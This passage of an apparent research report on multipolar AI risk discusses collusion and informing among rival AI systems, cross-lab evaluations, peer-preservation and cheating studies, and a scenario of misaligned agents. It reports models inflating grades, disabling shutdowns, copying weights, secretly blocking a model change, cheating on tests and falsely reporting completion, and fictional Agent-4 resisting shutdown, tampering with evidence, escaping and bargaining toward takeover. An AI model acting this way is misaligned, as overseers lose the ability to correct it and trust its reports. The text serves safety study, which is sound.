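| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Similar training, different companies |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Separate companies, but often a shared internet |
| Repeated, visible decisions | One-off decisions that others can't see | Long tasks, some of them in public |
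| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Wide knowledge of the world and of one another |

The number of systems matters most when one honest report can ruin a plot. Suppose each system involved has a 20% chance of reporting the plot to people. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 51% with three systems, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. If they all reason alike and reach the same decision, that chance is 80% however many there are. Twenty copies of one model may provide hardly more protection than a single copy.

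Drexler also thinks developers would want most of these arrangements anyway, because asking for several designs usually produces a better one, critics catch honest mistakes as well as lies, and a system that starts afresh on each problem gives more consistent results. He imagines large projects run like companies, where AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, specialised systems carry out small pieces of the work, and others monitor the budget. Such a project could do superintelligent work even though no part of it is an agent with its own plans for the world.

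In 2026, though, developers are moving towards agents that do whole jobs. As Lynch and colleagues note, they are giving these agents more tools and more freedom to act without asking. An agent that works for days with a company's email and files remembers a lot and knows its situation well, and by Drexler's list both make collusion easier.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI takeover, rejected the argument in an online exchange with Drexler in 2022. He thought it was hubris to expect people to stop twenty systems from cooperating if the systems were much smarter than people and would all gain by it. He argued that, without any ingenious scheme, each system could estimate how the others think and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People would be left out because they can't predict the systems' thinking well enough to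 take part. If they could, he added, they could bargain with one system and wouldn't need twenty.

Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Other participants asked whether developers could assign some systems to oppose the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thought nobody could control a system's goals that precisely with current training methods.

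Systems whose goals merely differ have a lot of room to make a deal. One participant imagined two systems that each want the whole universe for a different purpose. Both would rather get rid of people and flip a coin for the universe than give people time to switch them both off. A critic replied that such an alliance would last only until one partner could overpower the other, and that people could just as well be one of the partners. People could fill that role in principle, but only if they have something to offer that the systems can't more easily get from each other.

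Drexler and Yudkowsky have different kinds of system in mind. Drexler's systems have goals that end with the task, and they have little information about their circumstances or one another. Yudkowsky's systems have goals for the long-term future, understand their situation and can predict one another. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people would use them to protect the world from the stronger systems that would appear six months later. Drexler answered that people could have the weaker systems design and test defences in advance, so that stronger systems would achieve little whatever they planned.

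Yudkowsky also disliked having AI systems spy on one another, because they would have to become good at thinking about deception. He would rather build a system that works on a single engineering problem and never thinks about other minds, though he expected even that to fail.

Rival developers' agents already resemble the systems Yudkowsky describes in how much they know, but nobody has shown that they can predict one another well enough to rely on it. His argument is therefore stronger for systems well beyond today's. Drexler's argument is strongest when a single organisation decides what every system can see. That organisation could use several developers' models to make its critics more diverse. His argument is much less reassuring about three powerful agents that nobody has arranged to keep apart.

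### One aligned system among misaligned rivals

Suppose three developers each have a very capable system (A, B and C), and only A is aligned. A has a reason to report B and C even without a reward, because its goals match people's. It only needs people to believe its report, but B and C can accuse A in return.

Suppose that each of three systems, A, B and C, independently has a 30% chance of being misaligned, that aligned systems recognise misaligned ones and report them, and that misaligned systems accuse aligned ones and cover for each other. A accuses B and C, and both accuse A. If we ignore the possibility that all three are misaligned, A is either the only aligned system, which has a prior probability of 6.3% (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3), or the only misaligned one, at 14.7% (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7). People who sided with the majority would therefore shut down the only aligned system in 30% of such cases.

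A can do better by making a claim that people can check themselves. It is nearly impossible to verify that B wants to take over, but checking whether B has a copy on a particular server may take only a few minutes. In one simulation that Lynch and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly prevented a planned change to a model, then posted a summary that made the job look routine. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions about the run. A second AI system with access to the same files could have reported the problem earlier, and the lead could have confirmed it without trusting either system.

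Checking is harder when the systems belong to different companies. The evidence against B is on its developer's computers, and the developer won't want to open them to a competitor. A's developer would also profit if B were shut down, so even an honest accusation could look like a commercial attack. An outside evaluator with access to both companies, such as METR, would be better placed to examine the evidence.

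### When all the systems are partly aligned

A partly aligned system mostly does what people want but has some aims of its own. For example, it might dislike lying but also want to avoid being replaced. Carlsmith thinks researchers pay too little attention to such systems. Societies prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. He expects a similar mix of good motives and limited opportunities to remain useful for AI.

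A modest dislike of lying can greatly affect whether a system reports a rival. Suppose people offer system A 5% of the world's resources to expose system B, and B offers A half for helping it take over. A then joins B if the takeover has more than a 10% chance of success. If A also values staying honest as much as another 10% of the world's resources, that threshold rises to 30%.

The systems might still keep quiet about small faults. If A has exaggerated its own test results and B knows about it, A has a reason not to report B's shortcuts. A developer could promise leniency to a system that admits its own faults while reporting another's. This promise is easier to believe than one made to a system that has planned a takeover, because the developer has less reason to break its word when the faults are small.

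Another option, proposed in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), is a fund that pays an AI agent when it flags suspicious behaviour by another agent and an overseer confirms it. Even a moderate risk of exposure can discourage collusion. The paper also suggests using separate agents that only monitor the others. Because these agents wouldn't compete with the ones they watch, they would have less to gain by getting them into trouble.

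Whether paying AI systems to report on one another helps depends on how well people can verify the reports. Suppose a system earns 100 for a report that people confirm and loses 10 for one they reject. If people confirm 80% of true reports and 5% of false ones, a true report earns 78 on average and a false one loses 4.5. If people can't tell true reports from false ones and confirm half of each, both kinds earn 45 on average, so a system can make money by slandering its rivals.

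### When all the systems are misaligned

If all three systems are misaligned, any of them may still report another for selfish reasons. The system that expects the smallest share of a deal usually has the most to gain from reporting. Suppose people offer each system 5% of everything, and the three would divide the world equally after a takeover. Each would do better by joining the takeover if it had more than a 15% chance of success. But if C is so far behind that the others would give it only a tenth, C would do better by joining only if that chance were above 50%.

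A very close race may therefore produce fewer informers, because rivals of equal strength can expect equal shares. Adding more systems has the opposite effect. If twenty systems divided the world equally, each would get 5%, the same as people's offer, so even the slightest doubt about success would make reporting the better choice. Each would also have to worry that any of the other nineteen might report. If people reward only the first report, a system that thinks another is about to report has a reason to do so first. Yudkowsky would reply that systems able to predict one another would know that none of them was going to report.

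A report from a misaligned system is as useful as any other if people can verify it. But when one misaligned system, C, reports two others, A and B, its report works as a check only if people can also contain C. If they shut down A and B and then give C their work, C gains the influence its rivals lost.

### Whether people's promises are credible

A misaligned system will inform on another only if it believes that people will reward it as promised, whereas an aligned system doesn't need a reward. This is a commitment problem, because the informer gives up its secret first and people decide afterwards whether to keep their word. If A thinks there is only a 40% chance that they will, their offer of 5% of the world is worth 2% to it. A would then prefer B's offer of half the world whenever a takeover had more than a 4% chance of success.

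In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, a co-author of the draft on the polarity problem, proposed giving AI systems some legal rights. Their model has two players, humanity and one misaligned system, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

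Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Many small trades could then make peace worth more than a successful attack. Suppose trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it to 5,500. Attacking a side that holds back is worth 5,000, so holding back is now the better choice if the other side does the same. Peace becomes stable, but it still depends on trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

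These rights would also help an informer. A system with a bank account could receive a reward, and a court could order a company to pay it. But the same rights would give a misaligned system legal ways to accumulate money and make contracts with its rivals. A court also protects an informer only while people are in charge and the informer still has its original goals. If its developer retrains it after the report, it may no longer want what the reward was meant to buy.

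In 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi, Buck Shlegeris and others proposed that companies make deals with early misaligned systems. A system that is too weak to take over and expects to be replaced by a successor with different goals has little to lose, so it might reveal its misalignment or do honest safety research in exchange for resources it could use later. Companies could make such offers more believable by keeping small promises to current models, since later models may learn about this from their training data.

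Competition between companies makes these promises harder to keep. Suppose Google's model exposes one of OpenAI's models. Google gains from the report but doesn't control what happens to OpenAI's model, and OpenAI has no reason to reward the informer. If a model exposes its own developer's next system, the company that owes it a reward has lost months of work in a close race. A government or an independent fund would have less reason to break the promise, but AI systems would have to believe that it could overrule the companies.

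### Carlsmith's warning about relying on powerful AI systems

Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid ending up with one superintelligent system that can take over alone, though he finds that danger disturbingly plausible. His optimism depends on there being other powerful AI systems that could improve computer security, test safety measures and watch the most capable system. But these other systems could be dangerous too, and relying on them creates two new risks. They might join forces, or each might stop working for people and act on its own.

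The second danger is uncoordinated power-seeking, in which a system honestly helps people stop a rival but later turns against those people. Preventing collusion wouldn't help, and each system added as a check is another that might do this.

The value of these checks depends heavily on how correlated the systems' misalignment is. Suppose A turns out to be misaligned and people turn to B and C. If the three outcomes are independent and each system has a 30% risk of misalignment, there is a 91% chance that at least one of B and C is aligned. If the companies instead share the possibly unsound safety method from the earlier example, that chance is only 39%, so the checks would be most likely to fail when people needed them.

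Carlsmith calls a situation a global vulnerability condition if people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to seize it, because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed, or through some combination of the two. He expects the default path to superintelligent agents to lead to this condition. A takeover doesn't necessarily follow, since the systems may be well motivated or the restrictions may work. But a balance between powerful systems doesn't remove the vulnerability if people depend on every system in it.

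People have other resources too, including their existing infrastructure and AI systems that aren't dangerous in this way. Carlsmith thinks systems that don't make long-term plans, or that lack the awareness to pursue power, could do a lot of useful work. Drexler wants to use similar systems. They would be safer monitors than another company's frontier agent, if they are capable enough to understand what they are monitoring.

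### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can check one another's systems directly, without waiting for an AI system to report on a rival. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models and published the results on 27 August.

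Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models were consistently better. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming in tests. Opus 4 did worse on these tests when it could reason before answering than when it couldn't. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more answers.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models, or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their willingness to help people misuse them. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic also tested for flattery, whistleblowing and self-preservation.

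Each company published results unflattering to itself, which suggests that the exercise was more than marketing. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests covered some unusual areas, such as whistleblowing, that its own did not emphasise. A rival can therefore test for faults that a developer's own tests would miss, which is valuable if the developer has trained its models to pass those tests.

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better. In one set of tests, people had developed prompts by looking for weaknesses in particular models, and OpenAI then used the same prompts on the others, so a model could do well because nobody had looked for its weaknesses. Both companies had also agreed to take part, and they tested only public models. In a very close race, the most dangerous system might be one that its developer hasn't announced and doesn't want to share.

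### Whether models protect one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, act when doing their job would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one scenario, the model graded the other agent's year-end financial report, which showed steady losses. The company's rules required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, the model was moving files from a server that was about to close, and its instructions excluded the file containing the other agent's weights.

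The models also learned about their past dealings with the agent, which had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The prompt didn't mention protecting the agent, as Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Even so, all eight models sometimes protected it, for example by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. They did so more often when it had been cooperative, with rates as high as 99%, but sometimes protected even agents they recognised as uncooperative.

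A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the models with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that the behaviour exists and that a good past relationship increases it in most scenarios. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they repeated their own test of Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had made an unannounced change.

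The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in this test protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent. This result makes a special loyalty among AI systems less likely. The models may be reluctant to harm a colleague, as many human managers are. But a kind motive can distort a grade as much as a hostile one, so the result is the same for people who rely on the grade being honest.

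An AI judge scored some of the behaviour in both experiments, and one reader of the replication found the results hard to interpret without seeing the transcripts. More reasoning increased the protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and nobody has explained why. Some Claude models openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical, which at least lets people know that they need another judge.

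Lynch and colleagues saw a related pattern in their sabotage simulation, where the planned experiment would have altered a model in a way the AI agent had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 openly interfered with the experiment in 13 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10 and Grok 4.3 in 3. Interfering and then telling the team is much less dangerous than collusion, because the team can undo the change. But the runs still show that an agent may put its view of another model's welfare above its instructions.

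### Whether models report one another

The clearest evidence on reporting comes from *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), a preregistered study that put 1,260 agents, running on seven models, into teams of three. Each agent got a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that identifies leap years, while the faulty test counted 1900 as one.

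In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth teammate announced that it had cheated by writing in the answer the faulty test required. The researchers then checked whether the agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 90% of its reports, or 97% when told that a human auditor would read the team's chat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it in 87% either way. The other five models mentioned it in 0% to 20%.

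Telling agents about the auditor made no reliable difference to whether they reported the cheating. Across all the models, 31% reported it when told and 29% when not. However, the auditor was only supposed to review the chat, and reporting brought no reward or protection, so the experiment can't show how models would respond to a bounty or to a credible promise from their developer.

The five models that seldom reported their teammate usually cheated too, doing so in 77% to 100% of cases after the teammate's announcement, while neither Claude model ever cheated. An agent that has cheated may avoid drawing attention to a teammate that did the same. But GPT-5.6 Sol's silence has a simpler explanation. Its agents submitted their work as soon as the tests passed and never opened the teammate's message, so they had nothing to report.

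A dishonest teammate can also make others less honest. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of cases when its teammate said nothing, 98% when the teammate admitted cheating, and 45% when the teammate said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. Some agents told the user they were following the team's established practice. In 60 extra teams that mixed models from different developers, cheating rose from 60% to 72% when the teammate admitted cheating, but did not fall when the teammate said it had left the test failing. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but working with rival models won't necessarily make a model more honest.

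Models also differ when they manage other agents. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, AI managers dealt with subordinates that refused instructions. All the non-Anthropic models ended up threatening the subordinate, while Anthropic's did not. Grok and Gemini also falsely said the task was complete, so a person relying on them would not have learned that the subordinate had refused.

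Claude models look like the best informers in both experiments, but their honesty may depend on the consequences of a report. Claude has little reason to lie about a cheating teammate. But in Lynch and colleagues' labelling test, honest labels threatened something Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to value, and it usually gave dishonest ones. So a system that reliably reports a rival's cheating might still protect a rival that shares its values.

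## A detailed scenario with a one-month lead

Models of lags, attacks and deals usually treat each one separately. A scenario can show how they might interact, but its author has to choose one sequence of events. The scenario closest to a narrow race is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Steven Veld, a fellow of the MATS research programme in Berkeley, wrote it in early 2026 with advice from the group's staff. It revises *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4, that turns out to be misaligned.

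Veld changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. First, OpenBrain has two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind, whereas in *AI 2027* it has none. Second, Agent-4 resists being shut down, whereas in one of the two original endings OpenBrain simply shuts it down. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent, and AI persuasion more important. The Chinese developer, DeepCent, starts more than six months behind. The gaps between developers are close to the real ones in late 2026.

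Veld thinks these events are the most likely course from his starting point, but he told a reader that they are unlikely to happen exactly this way. If each of eight turning points had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. The scenario is more useful for working out which events the one-month lead causes and which depend on something else than as a forecast.

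### A race to release, and one careful company

In early 2027, none of the three American companies is willing to slow down, because a company that did would fall behind the other two. OpenBrain and then NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that carry more information than written words but that people can't read. Elaris experiments with neuralese, finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and keeps its models reasoning in text.

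The companies also hurry to sell their models because they need money for more computing power. One NeuroMorph model updates a hospital network's medication software and removes a safety check to make the software faster. Four intensive-care patients die. The model's records show that it had identified the risk and didn't tell the engineers.

After a public outcry, Congress requires the companies to submit their best models for government testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. NeuroMorph's research on models' internal activity then helps Elaris train a neuralese model, Elara-3, without the misbehaviour Elaris had seen earlier.

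The short lead explains why NeuroMorph released its model so early and why a second company with a different approach is near the frontier. That approach works, and Elara-3 turns out mostly aligned, because Veld assumes that alignment is easier, not because the lead is short. He is more optimistic about this than most of the AI Futures Project. Without that assumption, the rest of the story might have no powerful system acting in people's interests.

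In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's one-month lead is also growing by the summer, and when Agent-4 appears in September, neither American rival has anything equal to it. Agent-4 makes algorithmic research about fifty times faster, so even a one-month lead equals about four years of research at the old speed.

### Two misaligned systems join forces

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment, so it looks for a way to escape. Chinese spies have already stolen an earlier OpenBrain model, Agent-2, which DeepCent has turned into its leading system, Deep-1. Agent-4, which helps protect OpenBrain's computers, lets the next theft succeed, so a copy of it reaches DeepCent. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two systems agree to work together.

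Veld explained Deep-1's choice on the AI Futures Project's blog. Deep-1 could study Agent-4's weights without Agent-4's help, but this would be slow, and copying large parts of them might change Deep-1's own goals. It could also use copies of Agent-4 as researchers, but they would deliberately do poor work. If Deep-1 does nothing, some American model will overtake it, because the United States has far more computing power. Agent-4 can therefore insist on full cooperation or none.

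Agent-4 and Deep-1 spread hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout DeepCent's work. Each wants to betray the other eventually, but neither can seize power alone. A reader asked why Agent-4, which is much more capable, wouldn't take over the partnership. Veld answered that people at DeepCent still decide which models run, and they trust Deep-1 more than an American system. He conceded that it would have been more rational for Deep-1 to merge gradually.

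This alliance depends on stolen weights, Agent-4's decision to resist, and a lag much longer than a month that puts Deep-1 in a desperate position. The one-month gap between the American companies has little to do with it. The two systems' failures are also not fully independent. Deep-1 is a modified Agent-2, and Agent-4 is descended from Agent-2, so both may have inherited the same flaw. This part of the story is closer to one company's failure spreading through theft than to several companies failing separately.

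### Two systems judge each other

In October, a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain's internal evidence against Agent-4. NeuroMorph and Elaris, which had already discussed a merger, combine, and NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to evaluate each other. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of both and gives each the other's records. Within a week, the two AIs carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design.

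Elara-3 correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already tampered with the evidence, and it points out anything suspicious-looking in Elara-3's records. The human experts can't be sure which system to believe, but they conclude that a system with hostile goals could probably protect those goals from retraining, so the only remedy would be to shut it down and train a new one by other methods. The White House judges that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Elara-3 continues to run under strict controls.

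The close race helps people most at this point in the scenario. Elara-3 is capable enough to find evidence that people would have missed, and the United States can shut down its best system and still have another. A company with a three-year lead would have had no comparable outside system to evaluate its own and no replacement for it. However, the government has to act on an ambiguous report while it fears losing to China, and that depends on Veld's assumption of competence.

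Deep-1 quietly encourages Chinese experts to doubt the American results. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, since Deep-1 has learned enough to be nearly as capable. DeepCent renames Deep-1 to Deep-2. By then, a copy of Agent-4 has escaped.

### From the shutdown to a crisis

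In November, American intelligence finds that China has taken the lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. More than 300,000 automated researchers now work on Elara-3, and Elaris devotes a fifth of its computing power to alignment and control.

Officials in *AI 2027* consider using the same law to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. When the leading company has close rivals, the government can instead build up whichever company's system looks most trustworthy, but only if the President is willing to override private companies.

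Agent-4 then offers itself to governments around the world, telling their leaders that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gradually gain control over weapons, partly because frightened governments hand it to them.

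Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at 10%. They expect that chance to fall as Elara-3 improves, so they try to provoke a war among humans before it does. On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. On Elara-3's advice, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops. When the wider conflict they had hoped for doesn't come, Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer Elara-3 a deal.

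These events depend mainly on Agent-4's resistance, its skill at persuasion and other countries' fear of the United States. A narrow gap matters again only at the end, this time between Elara-3 and its two misaligned rivals. The United States has barely regained the lead when the offer arrives. With a much longer lead, Elara-3 might have been able to defeat the other two without a deal.

### Why the weaker side gets three quarters of space

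Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, so they offer to leave it alone in return for most of the universe beyond it.

| System | Share of space | Bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | 50% | Has China's computing power and its leaders' trust |
| Agent-4 | 25% | Has influence in several weaker countries |
| Elara-3, for the United States and its allies | 25%, and control of Earth | Would probably win a war but has the most to lose |

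If shares matched the chances of winning, the two misaligned systems would together get about 10% of space. Elara-3 has a 90% chance of winning a war, so in the simple bargaining model it would accept 25% only if fighting would do it harm equivalent to losing at least 65% of the prize.

Veld gives two reasons why Elara-3 might accept so little. The system cares about the people a war would kill, and it is as risk-averse as the people it represents. Suppose people value Earth and all of space at 100, Earth and a quarter of space at 95, and losing everything at 0. The deal is then worth 95, while a 90% chance of winning everything is worth 90, even before counting the deaths. The other two systems value space roughly in proportion to how much they get, so they would risk everything for a small chance of a huge gain.

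This explains why Elara-3 could accept a quarter, but it doesn't show that it had to. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have gained from any joint share above about 10%, so a tougher negotiator might have kept far more for people. Their threat to fight is believable because they expect to become irrelevant if they wait. But Veld chose the exact percentages, and they don't depend on a one-month lead, since an aligned system could face the same threat from any misaligned rival that can do enough damage.

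### How Consensus-1 enforces the deal

Elara-3 may soon be strong enough to break any promise it makes, so mutual dependence can't sustain this deal for long. The three systems therefore design a fourth, more powerful system, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their private division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division, but the other two hide it from the governments they work with.

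To enforce the treaty, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and it takes almost a year to make enough new chips that can run nothing else. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90% of their AI computing power. They cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new system, and inspectors watch the data centres. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. Countries then replace these measures with tamper-resistant devices that let inspectors confirm that servers aren't training new systems, and the data centres gradually come back online. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

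Veld acknowledges that the treaty could fail at any time during this period. He followed the version in which it holds, largely because that version was easier to model. The inspections work only because people had already invested in the technology. Even the three systems aren't certain that Consensus-1 will keep their bargain, because they had to solve their own alignment problem to build it.

A country's place in the settlement depends heavily on whose AI system represented it. Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies, and in the following decades it helps them overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes. Agent-4 and Deep-2, by contrast, had betrayed the leaders who trusted them.

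The AI Futures Project has since proposed that people make their own deal much earlier. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

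### What Veld concludes about close races

Veld thinks a narrow race has three main effects. Companies spend less on safety, which makes disaster more likely. They release powerful models sooner, which he thinks probably helps because the public and governments see what AI can do. The race also produces a wider variety of powerful systems, which could help or hurt because both an aligned system and a misaligned one become more likely to exist.

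He gave the first effect little weight in the story. OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*, so it has little left to cut. But the same pressure could have led Elaris to cut its safety share from 7% to 3% to keep up, and it might then have missed the warning signs in its own models. The scenario may therefore make a close race look safer than it would be.

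Whether variety helps depends on which kind of system has the advantage. An aligned system can make its case truthfully, and people will support it if they work out which system to trust. A misaligned system can break laws, act without permission, and exploit any area where attacking is easier than defending. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

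He also thinks some traits tend to persist from one model to the next. Elara-2 is honest about its own behaviour, so Elaris notices when the model's alignment starts to drift and can correct it before training Elara-3. Veld calls this process brittle because other goals learned in training can outweigh honesty.

### Doubts about the scenario

In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo said the upheaval and the treaty felt a bit too fast and optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won outright, or a third world war might have broken out. He took the story seriously anyway, because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also admitted that *AI 2027* was wrong to have Agent-4 accept its shutdown so quietly.

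Some readers doubted the deal because Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to reveal hidden weapons to make their threat believable. Veld replied that the two systems would attack immediately if Elara-3 refused, so it would have no time to use the information against them. Readers also asked why suspicious governments would sign the treaty. He answered that the governments had few alternatives and that all three AI systems were urging them to sign. This reply relies on superhuman persuasion as well as the balance of power.

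Other readers questioned how people react in the scenario. One expected four hospital deaths to be forgotten within days, and thought an angry public would demand a ban on AI rather than better alignment. Veld thought an inadequate or misguided government response was quite plausible. Another reader thought countries would destroy chip factories to stop their rivals. In a longer draft, Veld had estimated that cyberattacks would slow AI progress by only about 10%, but he agreed that an attack on Taiwan, where many of the best chips are made, was plausible. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether a merger between two leading AI companies would violate antitrust law.

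A more basic objection was that the hospital accident looks like carelessness, which is very different from a system pursuing private ambitions. Veld's story depends on both kinds of failure, and the first is not evidence that the second will follow. A close race might make a company more likely to miss such ambitions, but it doesn't explain how they arise.

### Other ways to divide the world

In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps racing, and Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. That successor and its Chinese rival then design a version of Consensus-1 that combines their goals. Neither AI cares about people, and Consensus-1 eventually kills almost everyone. In Veld's story, people survive because one of the three designers is on their side.

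In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and trains models that people can understand better. Veld was surprised that his own story ended so similarly after such a different middle. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. He didn't know whether this reflected something about the world or a limit of his imagination.

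In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen doubted that rival systems could trust each other enough to build a joint successor, and considered a lottery instead. Suppose a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both systems, a 40% chance of leaving only the stronger one and a 10% chance of leaving only the weaker one. If they instead held a lottery that gave the stronger system an 80% chance of winning and the weaker one 20%, then deleted the loser, each would double its chance of surviving. But they would still need someone to enforce the deletion.

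Gatlen also found *AI 2027* inconsistent in how it treats rivals. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, had explained that other American companies hardly feature because a small lead becomes a large capability gap when progress is fast enough. Yet the Chinese developer stays close enough to bargain. Veld's version partly resolves this, because OpenBrain pulls away from its American rivals and DeepCent catches up by stealing OpenBrain's models.

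In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "flash economy" in which AI systems divide territory with no aligned system among them and no enforcer. A company releases software for building automated organisations that negotiate and trade. Within five months, these organisations have deals with almost every major company, and they later give people free houses and food. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the others, but to avoid conflict they divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Their factories gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

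The three organisations can keep that agreement without a Consensus-1, because each fortifies its own sector against the other two. None of them has to hate people or plan a war. Critch argues that competition to produce more could lead to the same result whichever organisations took part, so aligning or shutting down one of them might not be enough. In Veld's story, one aligned system saves the Earth and a quarter of space, with help from a government that gives it most of the country's computing power. An aligned organisation in the flash economy would have no such help. If it left farms and rivers alone, it would probably grow more slowly than its rivals and have less to bargain with when they divided the land.

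## One dominant system or several: which is worse for people

Veld's scenario and the flash economy both begin with several powerful systems, but they stay separate only in the flash economy. Consensus-1 is close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though it serves several sets of goals. So even if a short lead produces several dangerous systems within weeks, a single power may control everything a few years later.

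### How several systems can become one

One system could defeat the others in an early attack, as in the timing model, but it could also outgrow them. Suppose A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If both grow by 10% a month, the ratio stays at 1.5. If A's size lets it grow by 12% a month while B still grows by 10%, A will be three times as strong as B after a little over three years.

In 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared competition among AI systems to strategy games in which players build empires. The largest empire usually grows until nothing can stop it if its opponents are computer-controlled, but human opponents see the danger and form a coalition against it. Millidge thinks a handful of AI systems would probably also unite against a leader, so a system that wants to rule alone has to win early. To do so, it must double its capability in much less time than its lead lasts. If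 training a successor takes three to six months, a system with a seven-week lead can't finish training one before its rival reaches the capability the leader had when it began.

Systems that learn new skills without retraining could improve faster than that. Millidge also points out that players in these games usually care only about relative power, whereas AI systems that want energy and materials can all gain by dividing them up.

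Bostrom expected an AI system with a decisive advantage to use it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), recounts Bostrom's reasons. An AI system would have fewer restraints than a human organisation, which might hold back because its members disagree, it isn't sure the plan would work, or it already has most of what it wants.

Wu doubts that a breakthrough would bring so much power so quickly. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test an atomic bomb until July 1945, and it didn't control the world even then. Rivals also need only enough strength to resist, and Wu thinks they can usually build that faster than the leader can build enough to dominate. This conflicts with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's provisional view that attacking will be faster than defending.

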